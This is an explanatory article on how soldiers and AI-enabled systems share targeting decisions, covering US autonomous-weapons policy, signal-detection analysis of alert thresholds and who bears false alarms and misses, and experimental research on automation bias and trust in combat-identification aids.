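# Soldiers and AI-enabled machines in combat: how decisions are shared and who bears the errors

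## How soldiers and machines share a decision, and who can be hurt when it is wrong

In human-machine teaming, people and AI software or robots each do part of one military task and depend on each other's output. The machine's share may be small. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that soldiers flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself on its target, by hand until its own guidance took over for the final dive. The machine's share can also be very large. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays Washington Post reporting that US forces used AI from the company Anthropic to help find nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

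The simplest argument for teaming soldiers with robots is that a robot can be shot instead of a person. Lacdan (2024), in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, reports the US Secretary of the Army's goal of "no blood for first contact". First contact is when an advancing unit and the enemy discover each other, and the soldiers in front often find out by coming under fire. The Army wanted robots in front instead. Its robotic combat vehicles, which soldiers control remotely, would scout ahead, escort other vehicles and draw fire as decoys. Brig. Gen. Phillip Kiniery, then head of the infantry school, wanted a squad that could stay in contact with the enemy for longer because the robot carries the burden. These were aims in 2024, and Lacdan gives no count of soldiers spared.

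The other argument is about information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that commanders have to combine a great deal of it quickly to make life-and-death decisions, and that they hope AI will help. AI might also catch mistakes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that several targeting experts hope for something as simple as an automatic check of a proposed target against Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly.

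### One strike, step by step

The steps of an attack are detection, identification, choice, firing and assessment, and a person or a machine can do at least part of each. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* illustrates the first three with a hypothetical strike.

Detection means noticing that something is there. A sentry can do it with binoculars. In the hypothetical strike, software does it by combining intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts from civilians who have seen unusual military movement.

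Identification means working out whether the thing is hostile, friendly or neither. Here the software places the site on a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, the sources behind it and an estimate of collateral damage (the likely harm to civilians and civilian buildings nearby). Closer to the front, soldiers often just need to know whose tank they are looking at. They may have an identification aid, a device or program that indicates whether a contact is probably friendly or hostile. Aircraft and some vehicles carry identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question-and-answer system that friendly craft use to identify themselves. A contact that does not answer may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transmitter.

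The next decision is whether to attack and, if so, which target and with what weapon. An analyst picks a target from the list and asks the software for options, and it pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to people nearby.

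A pilot can fire a weapon directly, or the firing can be partly automated. When Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal and detonate without a further command.

After a strike, someone has to find out what the weapon hit. An analyst can study drone or satellite pictures, or software can compare them with earlier ones. A mistake at this stage can send a second strike to the wrong place, or leave infantry facing a working gun they think was destroyed.

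In the hypothetical strike, people make every formal decision, but software has already listed and ranked the sites and estimated the civilian harm before the commander looks at the screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander can fairly easily reject an option on the screen, but would find it much harder to notice a site that never made the list or a family missing from the damage estimate.

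### Four ways to divide the work

Under remote control, a person sees through the machine's sensors, steers it and fires its weapon. The machine's only role is to let the person do this from a distance.

In a second arrangement, the machine recommends an action, and no weapon fires unless a person approves. Writers on the subject call this having a human "in the loop".

Supervisory control reverses that default. A person watches an automated process and steps in when it seems wrong, so the attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted or too slow. This is usually called having a human "on the loop", and the Pentagon's nearest category is the operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

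Finally, a machine may act alone within limits that people set beforehand, such as an area, a time window or a type of target. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters in this way since the early 1990s. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction is less clear in use. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definition does not make clear whether the drones may then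 search the area for the tanks one by one.

It is also impossible to tell from a weapon's hardware how much control its operator has. The defence company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has advertised them as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. An order or a software setting could presumably change the operator's role quickly, without any change to the hardware.

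A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans but, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not itself use force. Whether a person or the machine takes the final action is a poor guide to how much of the thinking the machine did. A Harpy has to recognise a radar signal, while the decision-support system in the hypothetical strike above weighs intercepts, images and gossip, and then estimates how many bystanders are at risk. The decision-support system is less regulated even though it does more of the judging.

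### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version on January 25, 2023, and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed craft that are remotely operated or crewed.

The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems mainly requires that weapons be designed to allow the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and officials review designs to check this. "Appropriate" has no formal definition. American diplomats said at the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their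 rules of engagement, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 reissue that the policy neither banned such weapons nor contained that phrase. Anyone proposing one had to pass a rigorous senior review or qualify for an exemption. The reissue grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits in it. A Pentagon official therefore promised more than the directive demands when telling Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive also leaves out the CIA, which has played an active part in the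 use of armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) objected.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that the directive also leaves out decision-support systems entirely. For soldiers working with targeting software, this omission matters more. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact, and they think the presumption is false. The hypothetical strike suggests they are right, at least when time is short and the commander cannot check the underlying intelligence.

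A 2021 Pentagon memo does cover such software, though it is a weaker check than the directive's reviews. It lists six tenets of "responsible AI", among them real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed one official on each of 10 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets or improving tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some of those sampled were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps towards the tenets.

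The Pentagon's planners expect the human role to shrink. Bloomberg reviewed a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. It describes a move from today's systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would change the human role from approval to supervisory control. Under the doctrine, commanders stay responsible whatever tool they use and must take care not to over-rely on AI output. Anthropic, whose software the Pentagon uses on its classified networks, fell out with the department over this question because the company holds that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

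The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to June 5, which puts the deadline at September 3. The update was still not public in late September, according to the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, and no report of its release has surfaced since. The department may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

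The United States has its own standard, but governments have not agreed on a common one. A draft UN text on autonomous weapons would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before an attack, and the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. US and Russian diplomats removed both requirements in Geneva in early September, three unnamed people told the Washington Post. The Post noted that the deleted passages resemble parts of the Americans' own directive. In November the countries gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

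### Errors, and the people they reach

A system that looks for threats can raise a false alarm, by labeling a friendly or harmless contact as a threat, or it can miss a real threat. Designers or users set a threshold, the strength of evidence at which the system reports a threat. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

Whether a wrong label leads to a wrong shot depends partly on the person reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst when a system combines many steps of analysis into a single recommendation and the operator is in a hurry. Under those conditions, the person who approves each target adds very little, and the second arrangement starts to work like the fourth. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore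 a machine that is right.

Armies want soldiers to have calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine only as far as it is reliable in the situation at hand. This is difficult because reliability can change with the situation. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A crew that learned in one place how far to trust its identification aid may therefore be badly wrong about the same device somewhere else. Language models add a further problem, because their output can sound completely confident when it is false.

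Errors can harm five groups of people. The first is operators, because many of them are within the enemy's reach. Robots have not yet taken many of them off the battlefield. Lacdan reports that in some cases the Army still needed two soldiers to run one robot, though it was working towards having one soldier run many. If the robot misses an ambush, the enemy may find its operators next.

Soldiers beside the machine depend on it but don't control it. An infantryman walking behind a robotic scout has no screen to monitor it and no way to overrule it, yet he can be hurt if it misses a gun position or turns the wrong way under fire.

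Other friendly units are exposed mostly to false alarms, which result in friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The scattered tanks raise the same danger on the ground. When drones search an area instead of following a known formation, the crew of any friendly tank that strays into it depends on the software to distinguish their tank from an enemy one.

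The people a system defends, such as troops asleep in a base protected by an air-defence battery, worry about missed attacks because a miss could kill them. They would accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, but pilots flying overhead would not, because a false alarm could get them shot down.

A false alarm can make civilians a target, and a miss can let through a rocket that hits their street. Civilians can also die when the target is identified correctly, if the estimate of how many people are nearby is too low.

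## How a warning threshold moves errors from one group of soldiers to another

The troops in the base and the pilots overhead want different thresholds. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how much each group gains or loses when the threshold moves.

An air-defence system might combine its measurements of a contact, such as its speed, its route and whether it answers the radio question, into a single score for how hostile it looks. A friendly aircraft that flies a normal route and answers promptly scores low, while one with a broken transmitter that is heading fast towards the base scores high. On a graph, the friends' scores form roughly a bell curve, and the enemies' scores form another further to the right. Errors arise where the curves overlap, because a score there could belong to a friend or an enemy. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn,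 Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl, which may mean a threat or just hard thinking.

Two numbers, sensitivity and threshold, describe such a detector. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The threshold is a vertical line on the graph, and the system flags every contact to the right of it. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that sensitivity usually depends on the technology and users can do little to change it, but anyone with access to the settings can move a threshold.

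The hit rate is the share of enemies that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of friends that it flags. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. When the threshold is so high that the system flags nobody, both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, until the system flags everybody and the curve reaches the top right. A useless detector's curve is a straight line between those corners. Greater sensitivity bows the curve towards the top left, where the system would flag every enemy and no friends. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, and reaching a higher curve requires better sensors, data or software.

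### A thousand contacts

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 contacts, 20 are hostile and 980 are friendly. The example assumes for now that the battery fires at whatever the system flags. At a loose setting, the system flags 95% of the hostile contacts (19) and 1% of the friendly ones (about 10). At a strict setting, it flags 80% of the hostile contacts (16) and 0.1% of the friendly ones (about 1).

Moving the warning threshold from the loose setting to the strict one cuts total errors from about 11 to about 5, but the detector remains about as sensitive as before. Its sensitivity (d′), calculated from the two rates using a formula in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020), is 3.97 at the loose setting and 3.93 at the strict one. The change spares about 9 friends who would have come under fire but lets 3 more threats through to the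 troops on the ground, and both groups might never learn of it.

At the loose setting, a third of the alerts are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because there are 49 friends for every enemy. The proportion of contacts that are hostile, called the base rate, strongly affects how far a crew can trust an alert. If only 2 contacts in 1,000 were hostile, the same system at the same setting would flag about 2 enemies and 10 friends, and five alerts in six would be wrong. If 200 were hostile, it would flag 190 enemies and 8 friends, and a crew could trust nearly every alert. A soldier can learn very little from an accuracy figure alone, because a system that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the original thousand contacts.

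### The best threshold

Firing at a contact risks hitting a friend, and holding fire risks sparing an enemy. Firing is the better bet when the chance that the contact is hostile, multiplied by the cost of a miss, is greater than the chance that it is friendly, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into a rule about how strong the evidence has to be. Engage when:

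**likelihood ratio > (probability friendly ÷ probability hostile) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an enemy is than a friend to produce the score on the screen. The cost of each error is how much worse it is than the correct decision.

In the example, the odds that a contact is friendly are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. A commander who thinks the two errors are equally bad should therefore fire only at contacts whose score is more than 49 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friendly. If failing to fire on an enemy is ten times worse than firing on a friendly, perhaps because one missile could kill a company asleep in its barracks, the required ratio drops to about 5.

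The formula can also be used to work out how an army would have to weigh misses against false alarms for a given threshold to be ideal. The loose setting is ideal only if the army regards a miss as about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The strict setting is ideal only if it regards a false alarm as about 1.7 times as bad as a miss. If these are the only two settings available, they are equally good when a miss is about 3 times as bad as a false alarm, because the strict setting spares 9 more friends than the loose one but lets through 3 more threats. Few commanders would want to endorse any of these ratios, but choosing a threshold means acting as if they had.

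The number of additional friends hit for each additional enemy caught also changes along the curve. If the battery relaxes the strict setting until the false-alarm rate is 0.2%, it hits about one more friend and catches about one more enemy. If it relaxes the loose setting from 1% to 2%, it hits ten more friends and catches, on average, less than half of one additional enemy.

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, warn against calling any threshold optimal without saying what it is optimal for. The threshold that minimises total errors, the one that minimises deaths in the base and the one the pilots would pick are all different.

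### Adding a person

With the system at its loose setting, a person could check each alert before the weapon fires. A good checker would independently stop 70% of the wrong alerts and mistakenly stop 5% of the right ones. A poor checker would also stop 5% of the right alerts, but only 10% of the wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Enemies engaged | Enemies missed | Friends engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose setting, no checker | 19 | 1 | about 10 |
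| Strict setting, no checker | 16 | 4 | about 1 |
| Loose setting, good checker | about 18 | about 2 | about 3 |
| Loose setting, poor checker | about 18 | about 2 | about 9 |

The good checker saves about 7 friends and misses one more threat, but this is a weaker case for keeping a human in the loop than it seems, because the machine could have made most of that trade alone. If the scores follow bell curves, the system would still catch nearly 18 enemies with the threshold raised until only 3 friends come under fire. The good checker therefore adds only about a quarter of one enemy caught per 1,000 contacts. The poor checker does harm, because a machine set to hit the same 9 friends would have caught 19 enemies instead of 18.

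This roughly matches Meyer and Kuchar's more general calculations of the best performance that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together. They found that the gain is largest when the two are about equally sensitive. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the machine has a d′ of 2 and the person has 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

Even these small gains require the person to give the alert exactly the right weight. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the person and the machine as two detectors, where the person shifts their own threshold according to the machine's output. At the loose setting, the odds are 49 to 1 that a contact is friendly before an alert, and about 2 to 1 that it is hostile after one. If the two errors are equally bad, the checker should let the attack go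 ahead after an alert unless their own evidence favours a friend by about two to one. If the system gives no alert, the odds are about 970 to 1 that the contact is friendly, and the checker should fire only on overwhelming evidence that it is hostile. People tend to shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection.

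Human checkers can still be useful. The calculation assumes that the machine performs as it did when its two rates were measured, and a person may help most when it no longer does.

### Errors that arrive together

The good checker's result also depends heavily on the checker judging alerts independently of the machine. To stop a wrong alert, a person has to be right when the machine is wrong, which is harder when both are looking at the same data, as they often are. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, note that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to see a coloured marking such as a red cross. If software mistakes a hospital for a barracks in an infrared picture, a checker looking at the same picture will probably make the same mistake.

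Faults in shared data can make a good checker perform as badly as a poor one. Suppose six out of every seven wrong alerts come from such faults, and the checker passes all of these because nothing on the screen looks odd. The checker still stops 70% of the remaining wrong alerts, but that is only 10% of the total, the same as the poor checker. Automation bias would produce the same figure, but here the checker is as skilled and alert as before, so telling them to concentrate harder would be useless. A radio call to the unit in question or a different kind of sensor might work. Meyer and Kuchar also assumed uncorrelated information, and they concede that their estimates of the best possible benefit are probably too high for this reason.

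Networks make it easy to count the same evidence twice. At the loose setting, an enemy is 95 times as likely as a friend to trigger an alert, so one alert raises the odds that a target is hostile to about 2 to 1. A second, independent alert would raise them to about 184 to 1. But if the second battery's screen is only repeating the first battery's report, the odds are still 2 to 1. An officer who takes the two hostile symbols for separate confirmations will be almost certain that the target is hostile, though about a third of such targets are friends.

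Shared software can also make many units fail at once. Suppose ten batteries are each tracking a different friendly aircraft of the same type, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that all ten fire on friendly aircraft is one in a hundred billion billion if their errors are independent, but one in a hundred if every error comes from a single shared flaw. The average loss is a tenth of an aircraft in both cases, so a test that measured only the false-alarm rate would not distinguish them. An air force could cope with occasionally losing one plane much more easily than with suddenly losing ten.

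Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the extreme version of this "mass fratricide". He argues that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical weapon, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down when they crossed the international date line, because testing had not caught how the software would handle it.

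The longer a weapon can act before someone intervenes, the more damage a flaw can do. Scharre compares three weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so a faulty seeker has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can destroy only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles, which was hypothetical when he wrote, could keep hitting friendly radars until it ran out of ammunition. A person who had to approve each shot could stop that drone after its first mistake. On this view, limiting losses is a much more important reason to have a person check than the small gain in average accuracy.

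The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is more doubtful about the person as a backup. Its *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) points out that operators often have a highly incomplete picture of what their machines are doing, and that adding a backup can make a system harder to understand and encourage people to take more risks. Both views can be right, because an operator who sees a friendly radar explode can stop firing without understanding the software, but one who doesn't learn what the drone hit has no reason to stop.

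### Setting the balance before the battle

Any threshold favours some people over others, so someone has to decide whom. In a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that this decision belongs in doctrine and with accountable leaders before the system is used in war, rather than with the soldier at the screen under fire.

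Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. It might be carrying explosives or somebody's shopping. The usual argument for leaving the decision to the soldiers is that they can read the context, such as how the van moves and whether that is normal for the area. Santoro replies that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle put them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and exhaustion, which is a poor basis for killing anyone. Either way, some threats will be missed and some civilians will die, and how many of each to accept is a question of policy. He would still have people watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong, but he would not rely on them to overrule individual decisions at the last second.

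Some evidence supports his low opinion of judgment in the field. Devitt and colleagues report an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured, which found that human error caused the vast majority. Attackers missed signs that civilians were present or mistook them for combatants. But an analysis of such incidents leaves out the occasions when a soldier looked again and held fire, so it can't establish that a preset rule would have done better.

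The dilemma about cues does not always hold, because a patrol that has spent months on one street may know whose van it is without anyone having recorded the fact. Santoro's case is strongest under the condition he sets, that the operator has no more information than the system. The checker with the shared infrared picture meets that condition, but a soldier at a roadblock who can see children in the back seat does not.

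He also considers the objection that combat is too novel for any model. He asks why one person under extreme time pressure would do better in a situation that defeats a system trained on extensive data. Sometimes the person wouldn't, but a baffled person can wait or ask someone, while a system can do so only if its designers gave it that option and it can detect that the situation is unfamiliar.

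Drift is also hard to detect. If the false-alarm rate at the strict setting tripled, the battery would fire on about 3 friends per 1,000 contacts instead of 1. Even at the original rate, chance would produce 3 or more about 8% of the time, so a monitor could not be sure that the rate had changed, and by then the battery would already have fired on the friends.

A more serious objection is that the right balance changes with the situation. In the earlier example, 20 of the thousand contacts were hostile, and moving from the loose setting to the strict one spared 9 friends and let through 3 more threats. If an attack begins and 200 of the contacts are hostile, the same change spares about 7 friends and lets through 30 more threats. A commander who considers the two errors equally bad should prefer the strict setting on the quiet day and the loose one during the attack. The harm each error does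 can also change, for example when the base fills up with wounded soldiers who can't run to a shelter.

This rules out a single fixed threshold, but leaders can still set a threshold for each situation in advance. American air defenders already do something similar. According to a training task reposted by Army Study Guide, crews under "weapons free" fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. Crews therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. The weapons status sets the threshold in the formula, while a separate warning, coded red, yellow or white, indicates the odds of an attack. The U.S. Army's air-defence manual, FM 3-01, places control of these fires under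 the joint force commander's directives and delegated authorities.

Letting each crew set its own threshold would be more flexible, but people seem to be bad at it. In the first of two experiments by Botzer and colleagues, 72 engineering students set the threshold for a system that flagged faulty products. They knew how common faults were and the penalty for each kind of error, and could change the setting after every ten products. No group found the best setting, though students came closest when they also knew how often an alert, or the lack of one, was correct. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, identify two reasons for such failures: users react strongly to false alarms, and they struggle to collect the information they need. A crew at the loose setting would get about ten false alarms for every missed threat, and might well raise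 the threshold for that reason alone.

These were students inspecting imaginary products, and the evidence is mixed. Botzer and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time and still performed nearly as well as those with an automatically optimised system. But a crew is also badly placed to weigh the two kinds of error, because it bears more of the harm from a miss than from a false alarm. If leaders don't set the balance, the manufacturer may do so, since, as UNIDIR observes, designers' choices reflect their own values about how much risk is acceptable.

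Deciding in advance works only if the decision reaches the people who fire. In 2015, US forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan even though the hospital had reported its location and was already on the no-strike list. Devitt and colleagues note that the strike was a short-notice operation to defend troops on the ground, and that procedures such as consulting the list may not suit such operations.

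## What controlled experiments show about relying on an imperfect machine

The checkers in the thousand-contact example stop a fixed share of wrong alerts, however the machine has just performed. Real people rely on a machine more or less as they get to know it, and psychologists have spent more than two decades measuring how, often with military tasks. They call it misuse when people rely on a machine more than its performance warrants, and disuse when people reject help they should have taken. As an example of disuse, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues, describes US Army drone operators who refuse the Shadow drone's highly reliable automatic landing and land it by hand, working through a long checklist that gives them extra chances to make a mistake.

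### Aids for telling friend from enemy

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, a nearby Army base, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was hiding in each one. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first assumed the aid was good, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Those who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

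The students' aid classified every slide, but some real identification aids cannot classify every target. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes two systems that let a gunner send a microwave or laser signal at a possible target. The aid reports a friend if the target returns the signal, but can only report "unknown" if it doesn't. As with IFF, an "unknown" target could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. It could also be a civilian or an ally with different equipment.

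A "friend" reply is usually safe to believe. An "unknown" reply is much harder to use, because its meaning depends on who else is in the area. Suppose that one friendly transponder in ten is broken and that no enemy has a transponder. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, the aid will report 55 unknowns, and 91% of them will be enemies. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, it will report 19 unknowns, and nearly half of them will be friends. If that second group is joined by 20 civilians without transponders, only about a quarter of the unknowns will be enemies. The aid never labels anyone as a threat, so a false alarm occurs only when a soldier reads "unknown" as "enemy" and is wrong.

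*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested whether people use an identification aid better when they know how reliable it is. Its 24 participants identified targets in a combat simulation, sometimes unaided and sometimes with an aid whose reliability varied. Half knew the reliability level and half had to work it out. The study measured how far each participant's threshold for shooting moved. Someone who uses the aid well should need less evidence to shoot at an unknown target when most unknowns are enemies, and more when many are friends. Participants who knew the reliability level adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who didn't.

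People's reliance on the aid, however, correlated with their trust in its replies but not with how reliable they believed it to be. Apparently, people can know how reliable an aid is without relying on it accordingly, though 24 participants are too few to settle how the two are related.

A reliability figure given in a briefing also goes out of date, as it would for a soldier who walks from the first of the three places above into the last. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, therefore worked on displays that show the aid's reliability with its answer. Such a display could be updated as the surroundings change, if someone can estimate the new figure.

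Most of this research took place on screens. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* is a rare exception, in which 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition from M16 rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. They wore goggles that let through varying amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the soldiers' decisions. If half the targets are friendly, an aid that is 60% reliable is only slightly better than tossing a coin, so a soldier in the darkest goggles had to choose between poor vision and a poor aid.

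### False alarms and misses do different damage

An overall reliability figure does not show which kind of error a machine makes. Rice and Hunt, in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had people search a series of images for an enemy target, much as a drone operator might. An aid gave a recommendation before each image, and they varied its reliability and the type of error it made. The experiment followed up earlier findings that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alert, while misses make them less willing to relax when there is no alert.

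False alarms may do more harm than this division suggests. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that an aid prone to false alarms made people less willing both to act on its alerts and to trust its silence, while misses only affected how they behaved when the aid was silent. If that holds for air-defence crews, it weakens the case for a loose threshold. Suppose the crew in the earlier example uses the loose setting and gets so tired of false alarms that it ignores one alert in five at random. It would engage only about 15 enemies, leaving the troops in the base less safe than if it had used the strict setting and acted on every alert, when it would have engaged 16. It would also fire on about 8 friends instead of 1.

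There is little evidence from serving operators. Wilson and colleagues ran an experiment for the US Army with 22 drone operators, using the simulator on which the Army trains crews for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. A target-identification aid alerted the operators to possible targets, and they had to verify each one. The aid had 90% accuracy and 10% false positives for one group, and 70% accuracy and 30% false positives for the other. The researchers wanted to produce a clear difference in trust between the groups so that they could use the method in later studies, but they did not succeed.

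The most tired operators trusted the good aid more, and the poor aid less, than their fresher colleagues did. This is odd, since one might expect tired people to accept whatever is on the screen. But dividing 22 people between two aids and three levels of fatigue leaves only about four in each group, so the pattern may well be due to chance.

Part of the difficulty may be that people need a long time to notice how good an aid is. An operator who sees two errors in the first ten alerts has learned almost nothing about which of these aids they have, because the better aid would produce exactly two errors 19% of the time and the worse one 23%. After a hundred alerts the difference would be obvious, but an infantryman may not survive a hundred uses of an identification aid, or may never learn which of its answers were wrong.

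### Who relies too much

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports by far the largest experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

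People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate how much they have. The study can't show whether a one-day course on AI would make soldiers more prone to automation bias, because nobody assigned people to know more or less about AI, and those who know a little may differ from the rest in other ways.

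Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how much people trusted AI in general, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent or less so. That description matters for armies because it is easy to change. A manufacturer's brochure or an enthusiastic briefing officer could presumably have a similar effect without any improvement in the adviser itself.

Some people will follow an adviser that has no information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and they performed much worse than they had alone. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) proposes that AI systems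 should estimate how far their users overtrust them and counter this where necessary. This could help when the software has low confidence in its answer. It would do little about errors made with high confidence, which are the errors where a human check is most useful.

Questionnaires about trust may not identify operators who rely too much on automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty military aviators each completed four trials of a computerised multitasking flight task. They could hand any of four subtasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, but it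 would probably have detected a strong one.

The aviators' use of the automation depended more on the situation. They were more likely to switch it on themselves for jobs that kept changing, such as tracking and managing resources, and more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. This means operators are most likely to accept a prompt when they have the least time to check whether the machine is right. A 10% increase in use went with a gain of about one point in the task score, although the aviators did not feel any less busy.

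### When the pair does worse than its better half

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was statistically significant but fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

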